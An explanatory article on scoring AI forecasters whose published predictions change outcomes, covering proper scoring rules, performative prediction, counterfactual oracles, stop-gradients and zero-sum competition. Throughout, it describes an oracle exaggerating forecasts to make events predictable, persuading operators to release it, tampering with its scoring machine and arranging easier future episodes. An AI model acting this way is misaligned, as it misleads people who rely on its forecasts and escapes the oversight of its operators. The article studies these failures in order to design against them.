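# Scoring AI Forecasters Whose Predictions Change the Outcome: Counterfactual Oracles, Stop-Gradients and Zero-Sum Competition

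## Why rewarding accuracy can reward changing the outcome

An oracle AI is an AI system that only answers questions or makes predictions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied the idea in 2012 as a safer way to use a very capable system, since the system pursues no goals of its own and people decide what to do with its answers. But people act on those answers, which can change the outcome. An inflation forecast changes what consumers buy, and a crime forecast changes where police patrol, so both can change the figures they predict. An oracle rewarded for accuracy can therefore increase its reward by getting better at forecasting or by giving predictions that make the outcome easier to forecast.

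Researchers have proposed three ways to stop an oracle from improving its score by influencing the outcome. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on predictions that nobody reads. Stop-gradients train the prediction while holding its effect on the world fixed. With zero-sum scoring, rival predictors compete to predict what would follow from each possible action. All three address a problem in the theory of scoring probability forecasts.

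### Grading a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to some event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule assigns the forecast a score, S(p, y), which the forecaster wants to be high. S(p, q) is the average score for reporting p when the true probability is q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects to get the highest score only by reporting 70%.

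The Brier score, from 1950, is −(p − y)². The log score, which dates back to at least 1952, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Both are strictly proper. Language models already train on the log score, since their usual cross-entropy loss is its negative. A linear score, which is p if the event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't, is not strictly proper, though it looks sensible. It rewards exaggeration, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.3 + 0.4p, which is largest at p = 1.

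Gneiting and Raftery's central theorem describes all the proper rules at once. Leaving aside some technical conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when it has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

where G is a strictly convex function, meaning a curve that bends upwards everywhere, and g(p) is its slope at p. With more than two outcomes, p, q and g become lists of numbers, but the formula keeps its shape. It has a simple picture behind it. Draw the curve G, then draw the straight line that touches it at the report p. The height of that line at q is the expected score. A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, so the best score available at q is the height of the curve itself, G(q), and the forecaster gets it by reporting q.

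The problem is that an honest forecaster's expected score, G(q), depends on the true probability q. For the Brier score, G(q) = −q(1 − q), which is −0.25 when the true probability is 50%, −0.09 when it is 90%, and 0 when the outcome is certain. For the log score, the values are about −0.69, −0.33 and 0. An honest forecaster of coin tosses therefore expects a worse score than an honest forecaster of sunrises, however skilled they are. No strictly proper scoring rule can make the expected score the same at every probability, because G is strictly convex and so always has its highest point at 0% or 100%.

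Rewarding accuracy is harmless as long as the forecaster can't make an unpredictable event predictable. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy stated this condition explicitly in 1956. Most later work on scoring rules simply assumes it.

### When the forecast moves its own target

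Economists noticed long ago that the condition can fail. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) discusses Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis, in which he argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because the public's reaction can make them wrong. Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 as performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the probability of the thing predicted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts both self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts as performative.

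In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues analysed how proper scoring rules behave when a forecast affects the outcome. Their response function f gives the true probability of the event, f(p), once people have read the forecast p. A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people react to it, so f(p) = p. They use this as their standard of honesty because a reader can rely on such a forecast. A performatively optimal prediction maximises S(p, f(p)), the expected score once the forecast's own effect is counted.

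A fixed point exists whenever f is continuous. If f is also damped, meaning that a change in the forecast always produces a proportionately smaller change in the true probability, there is exactly one. If f jumps, there may be none. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example in which officials impose distancing if and only if the predicted chance of many infections exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% then prevents the infections and any other forecast lets them happen, so no forecast matches the resulting probability.

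Here is a gentler case, with a response that is continuous and damped. An agency publishes an oracle's forecast of a fuel shortage. If nobody reads a forecast, the chance of a shortage is 50%. If people read the forecast p, the chance becomes

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

because a low number reassures drivers and a high one sends them to the pumps. Solving p = 0.3 + 0.5p gives a single fixed point at 60%. An agency that published 60% would be exactly right.

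Now grade the oracle with the Brier score. When the true probability is f, the expected score splits into two penalties:

−(p − f)² − f(1 − f)

The squared error (p − f)² measures how wrong the report is, and the variance f(1 − f) measures how uncertain the event is. If f were fixed, the report could not affect the variance, but here f depends on p. When we substitute f = 0.3 + 0.5p into the expected score and expand, the p² terms cancel, leaving −0.30 + 0.1p.

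| Published forecast | True probability | Squared error | Variance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.20 |

The expected score keeps rising until the oracle reports 100%. At that report, the oracle loses 0.04 for being wrong by 20 percentage points but gains 0.08 because the shortage is now easier to predict. The agency gets a wrong forecast and a shortage that is more likely than it needed to be. Publishing the forecast has made the expected score under a strictly proper rule linear in p, so the rule now rewards exaggeration just as the linear rule does.

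Switching to the log score helps a little. A report of 100% now risks an infinite penalty, so the best report is about 82%, which makes the true probability about 71%. Weakening the prediction's influence on the outcome helps more. If f(p) = 0.48 + 0.2p, the fixed point is still 60%, but the best report under the Brier score is roughly 63%, which makes the true probability roughly 61%.

### How far the best report strays from the truth

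Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper rule makes the fixed point optimal in general, even when damping ensures there is only one honest answer. For any such rule and any forecast that gives every outcome a probability above zero, there is a damped response function whose only fixed point is that forecast, yet some other report scores higher.

Their next theorem shows that these are not rare, contrived cases. For a yes-or-no event the reason takes one line of calculus. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative of S(p, f(p)) must be zero there, which works out to

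p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

The left side is the error in the report, and the right side is the strength of the forecast's influence, f′, multiplied by a ratio that depends only on the scoring rule. The error is zero only if the influence or the slope of G is zero at that report. Oesterheld and colleagues draw the response function at random from a suitably smooth distribution and show, for any number of outcomes, that an interior report (one that gives every outcome some chance) has probability zero of being both optimal and a fixed point.

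The same reasoning shows that, in general, the error is at most the sensitivity of f at the report times the size of g there, divided by a measure of how sharply G curves. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, this limit is the steepest slope of f times the distance between the report and 50%. In the fuel example the limit is 0.5 × 50, or 25 points, and the actual error is 20. For a damped response, the distance from the fixed point is at most the error limit divided by one minus the steepest slope of f. In the example that limit is 50 points, and the actual distance is 40.

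Since the error depends on G′/G″, a designer can try to make that ratio small everywhere. With two outcomes, setting G′(p) = e^(kp) achieves this, because the ratio is then 1/k at every p. In the fuel example, k = 50 brings the best report down to 62% and the true probability to 61%. But this rule penalizes a small misreport near two-thirds about 4,000 times as heavily as an equal misreport near one-half, so a model trained on it could predict very badly near one-half and lose almost no score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees a small error is uneven in this way, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

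Such a rule also gives the oracle an incentive to influence the outcome, even though its reports would be nearly accurate. When a response function has several fixed points, as when a bank run happens because people expect one, the exponential rule gives the largest reward for the fixed point where the event is most likely, whether or not anybody wants it to happen.

With three outcomes, even the accuracy guarantee fails. No proper rule can keep the error below a certain minimum for every response function of a given sensitivity. When the prediction's influence is weak, that minimum shrinks only in proportion to the sensitivity. Most questions worth asking an oracle have more than two possible answers, so this result rules out the most natural fix.

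Another fix would be to remove the variance penalty and penalize the oracle only for its error. Boeken and colleagues show that this elicits correct forecasts wherever a correct forecast exists. But nobody observes the error directly, and their unbiased estimate of it needs at least two outcomes drawn under the same forecast. That is feasible for hospital patients but not for a one-off fuel shortage.

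Oesterheld and colleagues estimated the typical size of these errors by simulating forecasts over five outcomes, using the quadratic score (the Brier score up to rescaling) and 1,000 randomly generated linear response functions. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948. On average, the best report was 0.100 from the true distribution (median 0.076) and 0.152 from the fixed point. These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities, so overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives a distance of about 0.100. Errors tended to be larger when forecasts had more influence on the outcome, but the correlation was weak (0.31), and the position of the fixed point mattered more.

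It is a toy model, as they acknowledge. Real publics don't respond linearly, their reactions aren't drawn at random, and the simulated oracle knows the response function exactly. The figures show that sizeable errors don't require a specially chosen response function, but they don't estimate how large a deployed forecaster's errors would be.

### How a model could come to use its influence

There is a good reason to doubt that a trained model would find the best-scoring report. Ordinary training shows a model questions with recorded answers and uses gradient descent to adjust the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have improved its score. This calculation treats the recorded answer as fixed, so it leaves out any effect the prediction has on the world.

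*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists four ways performative behaviour could appear anyway. The simplest is search, where a system compares candidate predictions by their expected score and outputs the highest-scoring one, either by design or because of something it picked up in training. In the fuel example, it would output 100%. Hudson, who also worked on the 2023 theorems, calls this the most likely and most dangerous route in a forum post, *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*. That is a judgement about future systems and is not based on measurements, but it explains why the theory concentrates on forecasters that deliberately maximise their score.

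Selection pressure outside gradient descent could also lead a forecaster to change the outcome. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with learners that had to predict two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so that zero was the right prediction for each. Predicting more than 0.5 for one number worsened the current score but improved the next one, because it removed the randomness from the other number on the next step. Learners that used plain gradient descent almost never did this. The experimenters then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and at intervals overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the learners often distorted their predictions, although the measure of performance was the same as before.

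The same pattern appeared in a simulated news recommender. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also shifted faster and further. The excess shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weak learners can't learn to raise their accuracy by changing users. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, so it can't show how much real readers would change. It does show that changing the training method, while keeping the same score, can make systems act on an incentive that previously had no visible effect. Selecting between finished systems could have a similar effect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) observes that people are likely to keep using whichever forecasting systems score best. However, the gaming it examines is betting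 heavily on one set of correlated outcomes, and it leaves open whether current models do even that.

Hudson's third route is generalisation. A model might train only on historical questions, where influence is impossible, and then answer live ones, where it knows that people will read its answers. Language-model forecasters are already trained on historical questions. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about events that had already resolved, using five strictly proper scoring rules as rewards. With the Brier reward, its average squared error on fresh questions fell from 0.186 to 0.165. On data like these, a model that reports its honest belief and a model that would exploit its influence if it had any get identical scores, so training does not favour either one. Hudson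 doubts that any training of this kind can instil incentives that generalise as desired. Turtel and colleagues also found that the five rules produced forecasters with noticeably different calibration, even though all five make honesty optimal in theory, so the theoretical incentive does not fully determine what a model learns.

Finally, developers may build powerful models by some method other than gradient-based updating, in which case the reassurance from plain gradient descent would no longer apply.

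As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to show a language-model forecaster shading its predictions to change the outcome, and none appears to have tested for this directly. In the closest work, *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) told GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro about the theory that market forecasts feed back into prices, then had them forecast past booms and busts, including the dot-com bubble. Those outcomes had already happened, so the forecasts could not affect them. A real test would need live or simulated readers whose reactions the model could anticipate, and a score that took into account what those readers then did.

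## Scoring only the predictions nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 study of oracles, proposed the counterfactual oracle with Xavier O'Rorke in 2017. They assumed, pessimistically, that the oracle has unlimited ability and that some answer would persuade its readers to release it, after which it could give itself far more reward than its operators ever would. Their design rewards the oracle only when nobody reads what it wrote. The oracle can still find the persuasive answer, but it gets no reward for persuading anyone with it.

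### How erasure removes the incentive

Each question is a separate episode. The oracle writes an answer, and then a random process that the oracle can't predict or influence determines whether the answer is erased. If it is erased, nobody sees it. The operators wait for the outcome, and an automatic system compares the outcome with the hidden answer and gives the oracle its reward. If the answer isn't erased, people read and use it, but the oracle gets zero reward whatever happens next, and the operators shut the oracle down.

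Call the erasure E, and let I_E be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If F is the quantity to predict and o is the oracle's output, the reward is

I_E S(F, o)

Read episodes add nothing, so the expected reward is P(E) × 𝔼[S(F, o) | E], where 𝔼 stands for an average. The oracle can't change P(E), because the random process fixes it. It can't change F either, because nobody reads o when E happens. With squared error as the score, the average splits into the same two penalties as before:

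𝔼[S(F, o) | E] = −(𝔼(F | E) − o)² − Var(F | E)

The oracle can no longer raise its score by exaggerating, because its answer no longer affects the variance. Its best answer is therefore o = 𝔼(F | E), the average outcome when nobody reads a forecast. An answer that would persuade people to release the oracle scores zero when they read it and poorly when they don't.

In the fuel-shortage example, a counterfactual oracle reports 50%, the chance of a shortage when nobody reads a forecast. When the agency publishes that number, the chance rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 55%, so the forecast is off by 5 points. The oracle scored on published forecasts is off by 20 points.

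Armstrong and O'Rorke also ran a small simulation, in which a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, a company earned its baseline profit. If people read it, the profit became 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the prediction, so a prediction of 6 for a company with a baseline of 6 led to a profit of 7.8.

The network's error fell to zero on erased episodes but not on read ones. When people read a trained network's prediction of the baseline b, the rule gives a profit of 1.3b, so the squared error is 0.09b². If the baselines are the whole numbers from 0 to 25, b² averages 212.5, and the mean squared error should be near 19. A network trained on read episodes could have brought that error to zero as well by predicting 1.75b, the one prediction that comes true once people read it, but this would have inflated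 every profit by 75%. The simulation confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't test the pessimistic case, because such a simple network could never have planned to manipulate anyone.

### A forecast of a world without the forecast

The most obvious drawback is that the answer assumes nobody reads it. Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that anyone who has read the answer knows this assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the oracle has described a different situation from the one they are in.

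How much this matters depends on the question. An eclipse happens the same way whether or not anyone reads the forecast. With a warning, people may want to know what would happen if nobody read it. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that someone who asks about future risks hopes the predictions will be self-defeating. In the distancing example from Boeken and colleagues, no published forecast can come true, but a counterfactual oracle can still give a definite answer. If officials do nothing without a forecast, the oracle reports that many infections are almost certain, and the officials then prevent them. The design is least useful to people who need to know what will happen after everybody has reacted, as investors usually do.

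Armstrong himself responded by looking for questions where what happens when nobody reads the prediction is still informative. In *Contest* (2019), he offered $1,000 for questions that were both safe and useful. In his example, the operators want to choose an AI safety team to fund. They commit to funding two randomly chosen teams if the oracle's answer is erased unread, and to comparing those teams a year later. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat its rival.

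The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested asking the oracle to predict the most highly rated posts on a research forum over some future period. After an erasure, researchers write their posts as usual and a program measures how closely the oracle's versions match. In every other episode, people get the research early. Dai won the prize for the best counterfactual question, and in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) Armstrong observed that the best entries all asked the oracle what people would have achieved by doing difficult work themselves. Scoring only unread predictions suits such questions because people still do the work when they have no prediction to read.

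No person may read the answer before the oracle is rewarded, so a machine has to do the scoring. That excludes any question where a person must judge the answer itself. People can still produce the correct answer for comparison, as the forum's researchers do, provided they work without seeing the oracle's answer. The result also has to arrive before the episode ends, and Armstrong's rules allow no further questions until then, so a question that takes a year to resolve keeps the oracle from answering any others during that year.

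For questions where erasure won't work, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed the low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a short list. People read the answer and the reward depends on what follows, so the oracle may well choose a self-fulfilling one. But a choice among a thousand options carries only about ten bits, far too few to convey a persuasive message. The operators must check each answer before they ask a related question, because two oracles answering together could each supply part of a longer message.

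Erasure also makes feedback scarce. If the operators erase one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions yield 100 scored episodes, and in each of those the operators lose an answer they wanted. They can train the model on historical data first and use erasures only to keep it up to date. Another problem is that a learner might treat the zero reward on read answers as evidence that those answers were bad. Operators can easily prevent this by skipping the training update on read episodes and recording nothing. In Holtman's variant, erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so the forecasts are only as good as that imagined world.

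### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argued that for machine learning the design amounts to a familiar method, online supervised learning. An erased episode is one that the operators have selected for training. A fixed formula compares the oracle's output with a correct answer, or label, produced without any influence from the output. Training continues for as long as people use the oracle, so the oracle can adjust as the world changes.

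Paul Christiano had already described the same arrangement as counterfactual oversight, in which a system predicts what a human overseer would have told it to do. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why random selection helps. Developers normally collect data, train a model and then deploy it, so live cases may differ from the training cases. If they instead pick the training cases at random after the model has answered, and the model can't predict which will be picked, then training cases can't differ from live ones in any way the model could detect. A model that behaves well on the training cases must therefore behave well on the live ones.

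Critics of the oracle design replied that this leaves little that is new, since developers already train models in a sandbox, fix their weights and deploy them. Dai answered that a model with fixed weights becomes outdated and may have picked up accidental patterns in its training data, and that random selection during deployment deals with both problems. Christiano partly agrees with the critics. He thinks the full procedure is excessive for most purposes and close to what careful developers already do. He values it for extreme cases, because it offers a robust solution with fairly low overhead if those problems become severe in very powerful systems.

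Christiano's guarantee is only that the oracle answers in the same way whether or not anyone will read the answer. The consequences still depend on whether someone reads it, as the 55% chance of a shortage shows. The guarantee also holds only on average. If the operators erase 1% of answers, a single disastrous answer has a 99% chance of being read before it is scored.

### When people still read another oracle

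Erasing an answer isolates the oracle only if no other forecast reaches the public in its place. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world where nobody reads its own answer but people read the other oracle's.

Suppose two agencies do this with the fuel shortage, and that drivers who miss one forecast react to the other as before. If the second oracle reports 50%, the first oracle's best answer is 55%. The best reply to 55% is 57.5%, the best reply to that is 58.75%, and the sequence converges to the fixed point, 60%. Each oracle answers as if its own forecast will go unread, yet together they arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast. This is harmless here because 60% is accurate and is the only fixed point. If there were several fixed points, as in a bank run,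 the oracles could settle on a bad one without anybody having chosen it.

A single operator can cause the same leak. People want answers, so after an erasure they may well ask the question again in different words, and the new answer then affects the outcome used to score the erased one. Armstrong's contest rules generally barred a second oracle from working on the same problem. A commenter under Dai's post pointed out that separate organisations would need to share a random number generator and erase their answers together.

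Having the oracle predict a world where it doesn't exist fails too, because people in that world would build another oracle. Predicting a world where oracles are impossible would avoid this problem, but Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train an oracle to do it, since nobody can observe how questions turn out in that world. For some questions, that world would also be too unlike the real one for the predictions to be useful.

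Contest entrant cousin_it proposed asking the oracle for the most useful message that people would write to their past selves after a week without its answer. But if a hostile AI emerged during that week, it could write the message, and the oracle would pass it to a world where people read it. If oracles' prediction periods overlapped, such messages could travel back from much further in the future. Dai objected that the AI would have to give something up in its own world to gain power in a world where the erasure never happened, and not every decision theory recommends that. cousin_it later accepted that operators could break the chain by suspending all oracle use for N days whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead has an erasure. A message could still travel back one step under this rule. Armstrong gave cousin_it $150 for finding the flaw.

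### What training might produce instead

The derivation assumes that the oracle can raise its score only through accuracy. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in a comment on Dai's post, because a physical machine computes the score and a capable system might tamper with it. Making the machine very hard to hack brings back the old problem of containing a hostile system. Dai replied that a stored answer and a simple distance formula give an attacker much less to exploit than a human reader does. Another commenter added that gradient descent wouldn't train a model to tamper, so the question was what kind of model the training produces.

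Dai first wrote that reward hacking can't happen in this setting, but changed position after the discussion. One model might minimise the true distance between its answer and the label, while another minimises the number the scoring machine outputs. They behave identically until there is a chance to hack the machine, so nobody can tell them apart by their training scores. Even the first model could reduce the distance by changing the label. A safe model would predict as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does. Dai thought this was "a rather unnatural kind of agent" for training to find.

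Rubi and Johannes raise a similar worry about models that can predict that people will read their answers. They compare such a model to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman, who knows the fight is fictional but may still pick an answer to impress friends. Similarly, a model could describe a world where nobody reads its prediction, but slant the description to affect the real world. Erasure makes an oracle safe only if that effect doesn't influence the model's answer, and Rubi and Johannes know of no training process that makes this more likely.

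A model might skew an answer to get easier questions later. A commenter called Ofer described a training rule that would encourage this by scrambling the model's parameters after each failed episode and leaving them alone after each success. Any model that lasts under this rule must keep succeeding, perhaps by arranging easy episodes for itself. On 9 November 2019 Ofer added a correction, saying that the argument no longer seemed to apply to common practical learning algorithms. Gradient descent on a single episode discourages a model from sacrificing accuracy now for accuracy later. Ofer still thought the argument might hold for evolutionary methods, which fits the finding by Krueger and colleagues that population-based training brought out this kind of behaviour.

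Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, was less reassured, because training might find models that look beyond the current episode more easily, even if nothing rewards them for it. Rubi and Johannes think it at least plausible that models will attend only to the current question by default, though they know of no way to guarantee it. They also see a reason for optimism about honest reporting, which is that a model that works out a probability and reports it has less to compute than one that also works out which report would score best, and the two do equally well in training. There is little experimental evidence for any of these arguments.

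### Scientist AI

The most prominent recent use of the idea is in Scientist AI, a proposed system that estimates probabilities from a fixed dataset and has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and they accept that even a purely predictive system might end up choosing among self-fulfilling prophecies. To address this, they suggest asking counterfactual questions, such as how likely an event is if the system's output is "immediately deleted".

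This approach borrows Armstrong and O'Rorke's scenario without the random erasures, so the model has to generalise to a situation its operators never create. If the imagined situation contradicts the training data, any probability would satisfy the training objective. Since people will in fact read the answer, a second copy of the system estimates whether showing it would cause harm.

According to Heitzig, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, still recommended counterfactual questions in March 2026. By July the project had a different answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have the predictor estimate how likely an event would be if the system published a particular number q. They want the published number to satisfy

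q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

Here Q is the predictor's estimate for event y in context x, and do(Q̃ = q) means that the system publishes q. The formula is the fixed-point condition f(p) = p, with the predictor's estimate in place of the true response. In the fuel example, a system with a good predictor would publish 60%. Separate code chooses the number to publish. If several numbers satisfy the condition, the code selects one by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as safety. If none does, it can choose one that comes close to satisfying it. The training process never rewards the predictor for what happens after publication.

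Heitzig also wants answers that remain correct once people read them, but objects to letting anything choose when several answers would. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be correct if reported. Whatever picks between them decides the company's future. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, determined by a mathematical rule, that stays correct however readers narrow it down. In the fuel shortage example, if drivers react to a range as they would to some number inside it, the answer is 50% to 60%, with the counterfactual oracle's forecast at one end and the fixed point at the other.

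## Training the prediction while holding its effects fixed

A counterfactual oracle's answer can become wrong as soon as people act on it. Oesterheld and colleagues also examined a way to get forecasts that stay right when people act on them. People read every forecast and the score depends on what happens next, but training adjusts the forecast only to fit the outcome, not to influence it. Two of the team, Treutlein and Hudson, had already argued for this approach in a forum post.

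The method uses a stop-gradient, an instruction that makes training software treat a quantity as a constant. The software still uses the quantity's current value to compute how to adjust the model, but leaves out how that adjustment would change the value.

### Two gradients for the same forecast

In the fuel-shortage example, publishing a forecast p makes the true probability f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, and the expected Brier score is −0.30 + 0.1p. The score rises with p at a constant rate, a gradient of 0.1, so training that follows this gradient keeps raising the forecast until it reaches 100%.

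Now put a stop-gradient in front of f(p). The software treats the true probability as a fixed number q, so the expected score is −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² and its gradient is 2(q − p). Substituting the current value of q gives

2(f(p) − p) = 0.6 − p

The stop-gradient update is positive when the forecast is below 60%, negative when it is above 60%, and zero at the fixed point of 60%, so training stops there. If the forecast is 80%, the true probability is 70%, so the stop-gradient update lowers the forecast, while following the full gradient would raise it further.

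For any smooth, strictly proper rule, the full gradient has two parts:

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p)

The first part of the gradient moves the forecast towards the true probability. The second part comes from shifting the true probability to a value where honest forecasts score better, and the stop-gradient removes it. In the fuel example, the second part is p − 0.5, so the full gradient never reaches zero.

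### A predictor and a world model

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction p\* performatively stable if p = p\* maximises S(p, f(p\*)), where f(p\*) stays fixed while p varies. This means no other forecast would have scored better in the situation that p\* produced.

Under a strictly proper rule, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points of f. If p\* is stable, it gets the best expected score when the outcome has probability f(p\*). Only the report f(p\*) gets that score, so p\* = f(p\*). Conversely, if p\* = f(p\*), then p\* is the best report against f(p\*), so it is stable.

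Treutlein and Hudson describe the same condition as a game between two parts of an oracle. A predictor chooses the report p and receives S(p, q). A world model chooses its belief q and receives −½(f(p) − q)², which is highest when q equals f(p), the actual probability once people have read p. The game is in equilibrium, meaning that neither part can gain by changing only its own number, only when p = q and q = f(p). In the fuel example, both numbers are 60%.

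The two parts have to choose simultaneously. If the predictor moves first and accounts for the world model's response, it can pick p for its effect on q, and it reports 100% again.

A model might learn to play the simultaneous game by training on historical data. It could learn an accurate world model and learn to report what it predicts, without learning to choose reports for their effects, because doing so gains nothing on questions that have already resolved. The game only shows where such a system would end up, not whether a real network would learn this.

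### Getting to the fixed point

The simplest procedure is repeated risk minimisation. The operators publish a forecast, find the best report for the probability that results, publish that, and repeat. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report after publishing p is f(p), so a first forecast of 50% climbs towards 60% by the same steps as the two agencies' oracles. The gap halves each time because the slope of f is 0.5. The procedure converges from any starting point if f is damped everywhere, and from a starting point close to a fixed point if the slope there is between −1 and 1.

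Repeated gradient ascent publishes a new forecast after each small adjustment. It converges as long as the slope of the true probability with respect to the forecast is below 1 and the steps are small enough, so it can converge on self-defeating forecasts when repeated risk minimisation doesn't. Suppose each extra point in a forecast lowers the true probability by 1.5 points, with a fixed point at 50%. Repeated risk minimisation goes from 52% to 47%, then to 54.5% and about 43%, and ends up swinging between 0% and 100%. With the Brier score and a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent halves the distance from 50% at every step.

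With more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove local convergence under a stricter condition, that the forecast's influence at the fixed point is smaller than the ratio of G's least curvature to its greatest there. For the quadratic score that ratio is 1, so any influence below 1 is enough.

Most convergence proofs for performative prediction also assume a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. *Performative Prediction made practical* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) describes a test in which a two-layer neural network, retrained one gradient step at a time, still settled at a stable point. This is encouraging, but the test used only one dataset, of loan applicants, and simulated how they changed their finances in response to the model. *The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that convergence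 can fail when the assumptions are even slightly violated.

This research usually treats stable points as second best, and one of the blog post's examples shows why. A retailer trains a model to set prices, and demand falls as prices rise. Each retraining treats current demand as fixed, so the price keeps rising until expected demand is zero. The price that maximises revenue is lower, and the model can find it only by accounting for its own effect on demand. Ignoring that effect is a mistake for a retailer, who wants revenue, but the stable point is the better target for people who consult an oracle, because they want an accurate forecast and have no use for its high score.

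Retraining also has a practical advantage because it doesn't require knowing f. The blog post argues that people often prefer retraining for this reason, since learning how the public reacts could mean deploying several models on different groups just to collect data.

### Learning from outcomes

An oracle's trainers never observe f(p), only whether the event happened. Ordinary supervised training needs no change to handle this. Suppose the published forecast is 80%, which makes the true probability 70%. With the Brier score, the gradient is 2(y − p), which is 0.4 if the shortage happens and −1.6 if it doesn't. The average is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 1.6 = −0.2, which is the stop-gradient value.

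Ordinary training already treats the recorded outcome as fixed, so nobody has to add a stop-gradient here. Oesterheld and colleagues don't prove that learning from single outcomes converges, but they cite a similar result that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved in 2020.

Armstrong's backwards-facing oracle learns from all past outcomes instead of the latest one. Treutlein and Hudson analysed a version that adjusts each new forecast to improve its average score against those outcomes. If its forecasts settle on a probability p\* strictly between 0% and 100%, and f is continuous, then p\* must be a fixed point, meaning f(p\*) = p\*. This is because the share of outcomes from before the forecasts settled shrinks toward zero, so the average outcome approaches f(p\*). The proof doesn't show that the forecasts will settle.

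No-regret learning reaches a similar result even if the forecasts never converge. Regret is the gap between the forecaster's total score and that of an ideal expert. The expert knows the true probability f(p) after each forecast p, but not the outcome, and is scored on the outcomes that the forecaster's predictions produced. With the Brier score, the expected regret on each question is (p − f(p))². In the fuel example, an oracle that always publishes 100% has an expected regret of 0.04 per question, and one that always publishes 60% has none, even though 100% earns the higher score. Under some continuity and boundedness conditions, average regret falls to zero if and only if average prediction error does.

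The choice of expert matters because, if the expert's own forecasts could change the outcomes, low regret would require the performatively optimal forecast. An expert chosen with hindsight causes the same problem. It would have predicted every outcome with certainty and so always gets a perfect Brier score, which means that minimising regret against it is the same as maximising one's own score.

### Many forecasters with little influence each

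A prediction market can weaken the incentive without a stop-gradient. In the model Oesterheld and colleagues use, each trader submits one probability, the public reacts to the weighted average, and each trader's score depends on the outcome. A trader with little weight can barely move the outcome, so accuracy is almost the only way to score well. Under the Brier score, a trader's error on a yes-or-no event is at most the product of the trader's weight, the absolute value of the slope of f, and the distance between the trader's report and 50%.

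If the traders in the fuel example have equal weight, the equilibrium market forecast is 70% with two traders, about 61.1% with ten and about 60.1% with a hundred. The model assumes that every trader knows f and that an equilibrium exists. One trader with a large weight can also make the market forecast wrong while the small traders stay accurate. A reader could then get a more accurate forecast from the small traders, unless everybody consulted them, which would give them the influence they had lacked.

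### Training methods that let the incentive back in

Policy gradients, a common reinforcement learning method, try different predictions and make the ones that scored higher more likely. In the fuel example, reports near 100% score higher on average, so this method pushes the oracle towards them. Q-learning estimates the score of each possible prediction and picks the highest-scoring one, which is also 100%. Neither method needs to calculate how drivers react, because the scores already include the effect of their reaction.

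Turtel and colleagues trained language-model forecasters using scores as rewards, but only on questions that had already resolved. The same kind of training on live questions, with published forecasts, could reward a forecaster for influencing the outcome.

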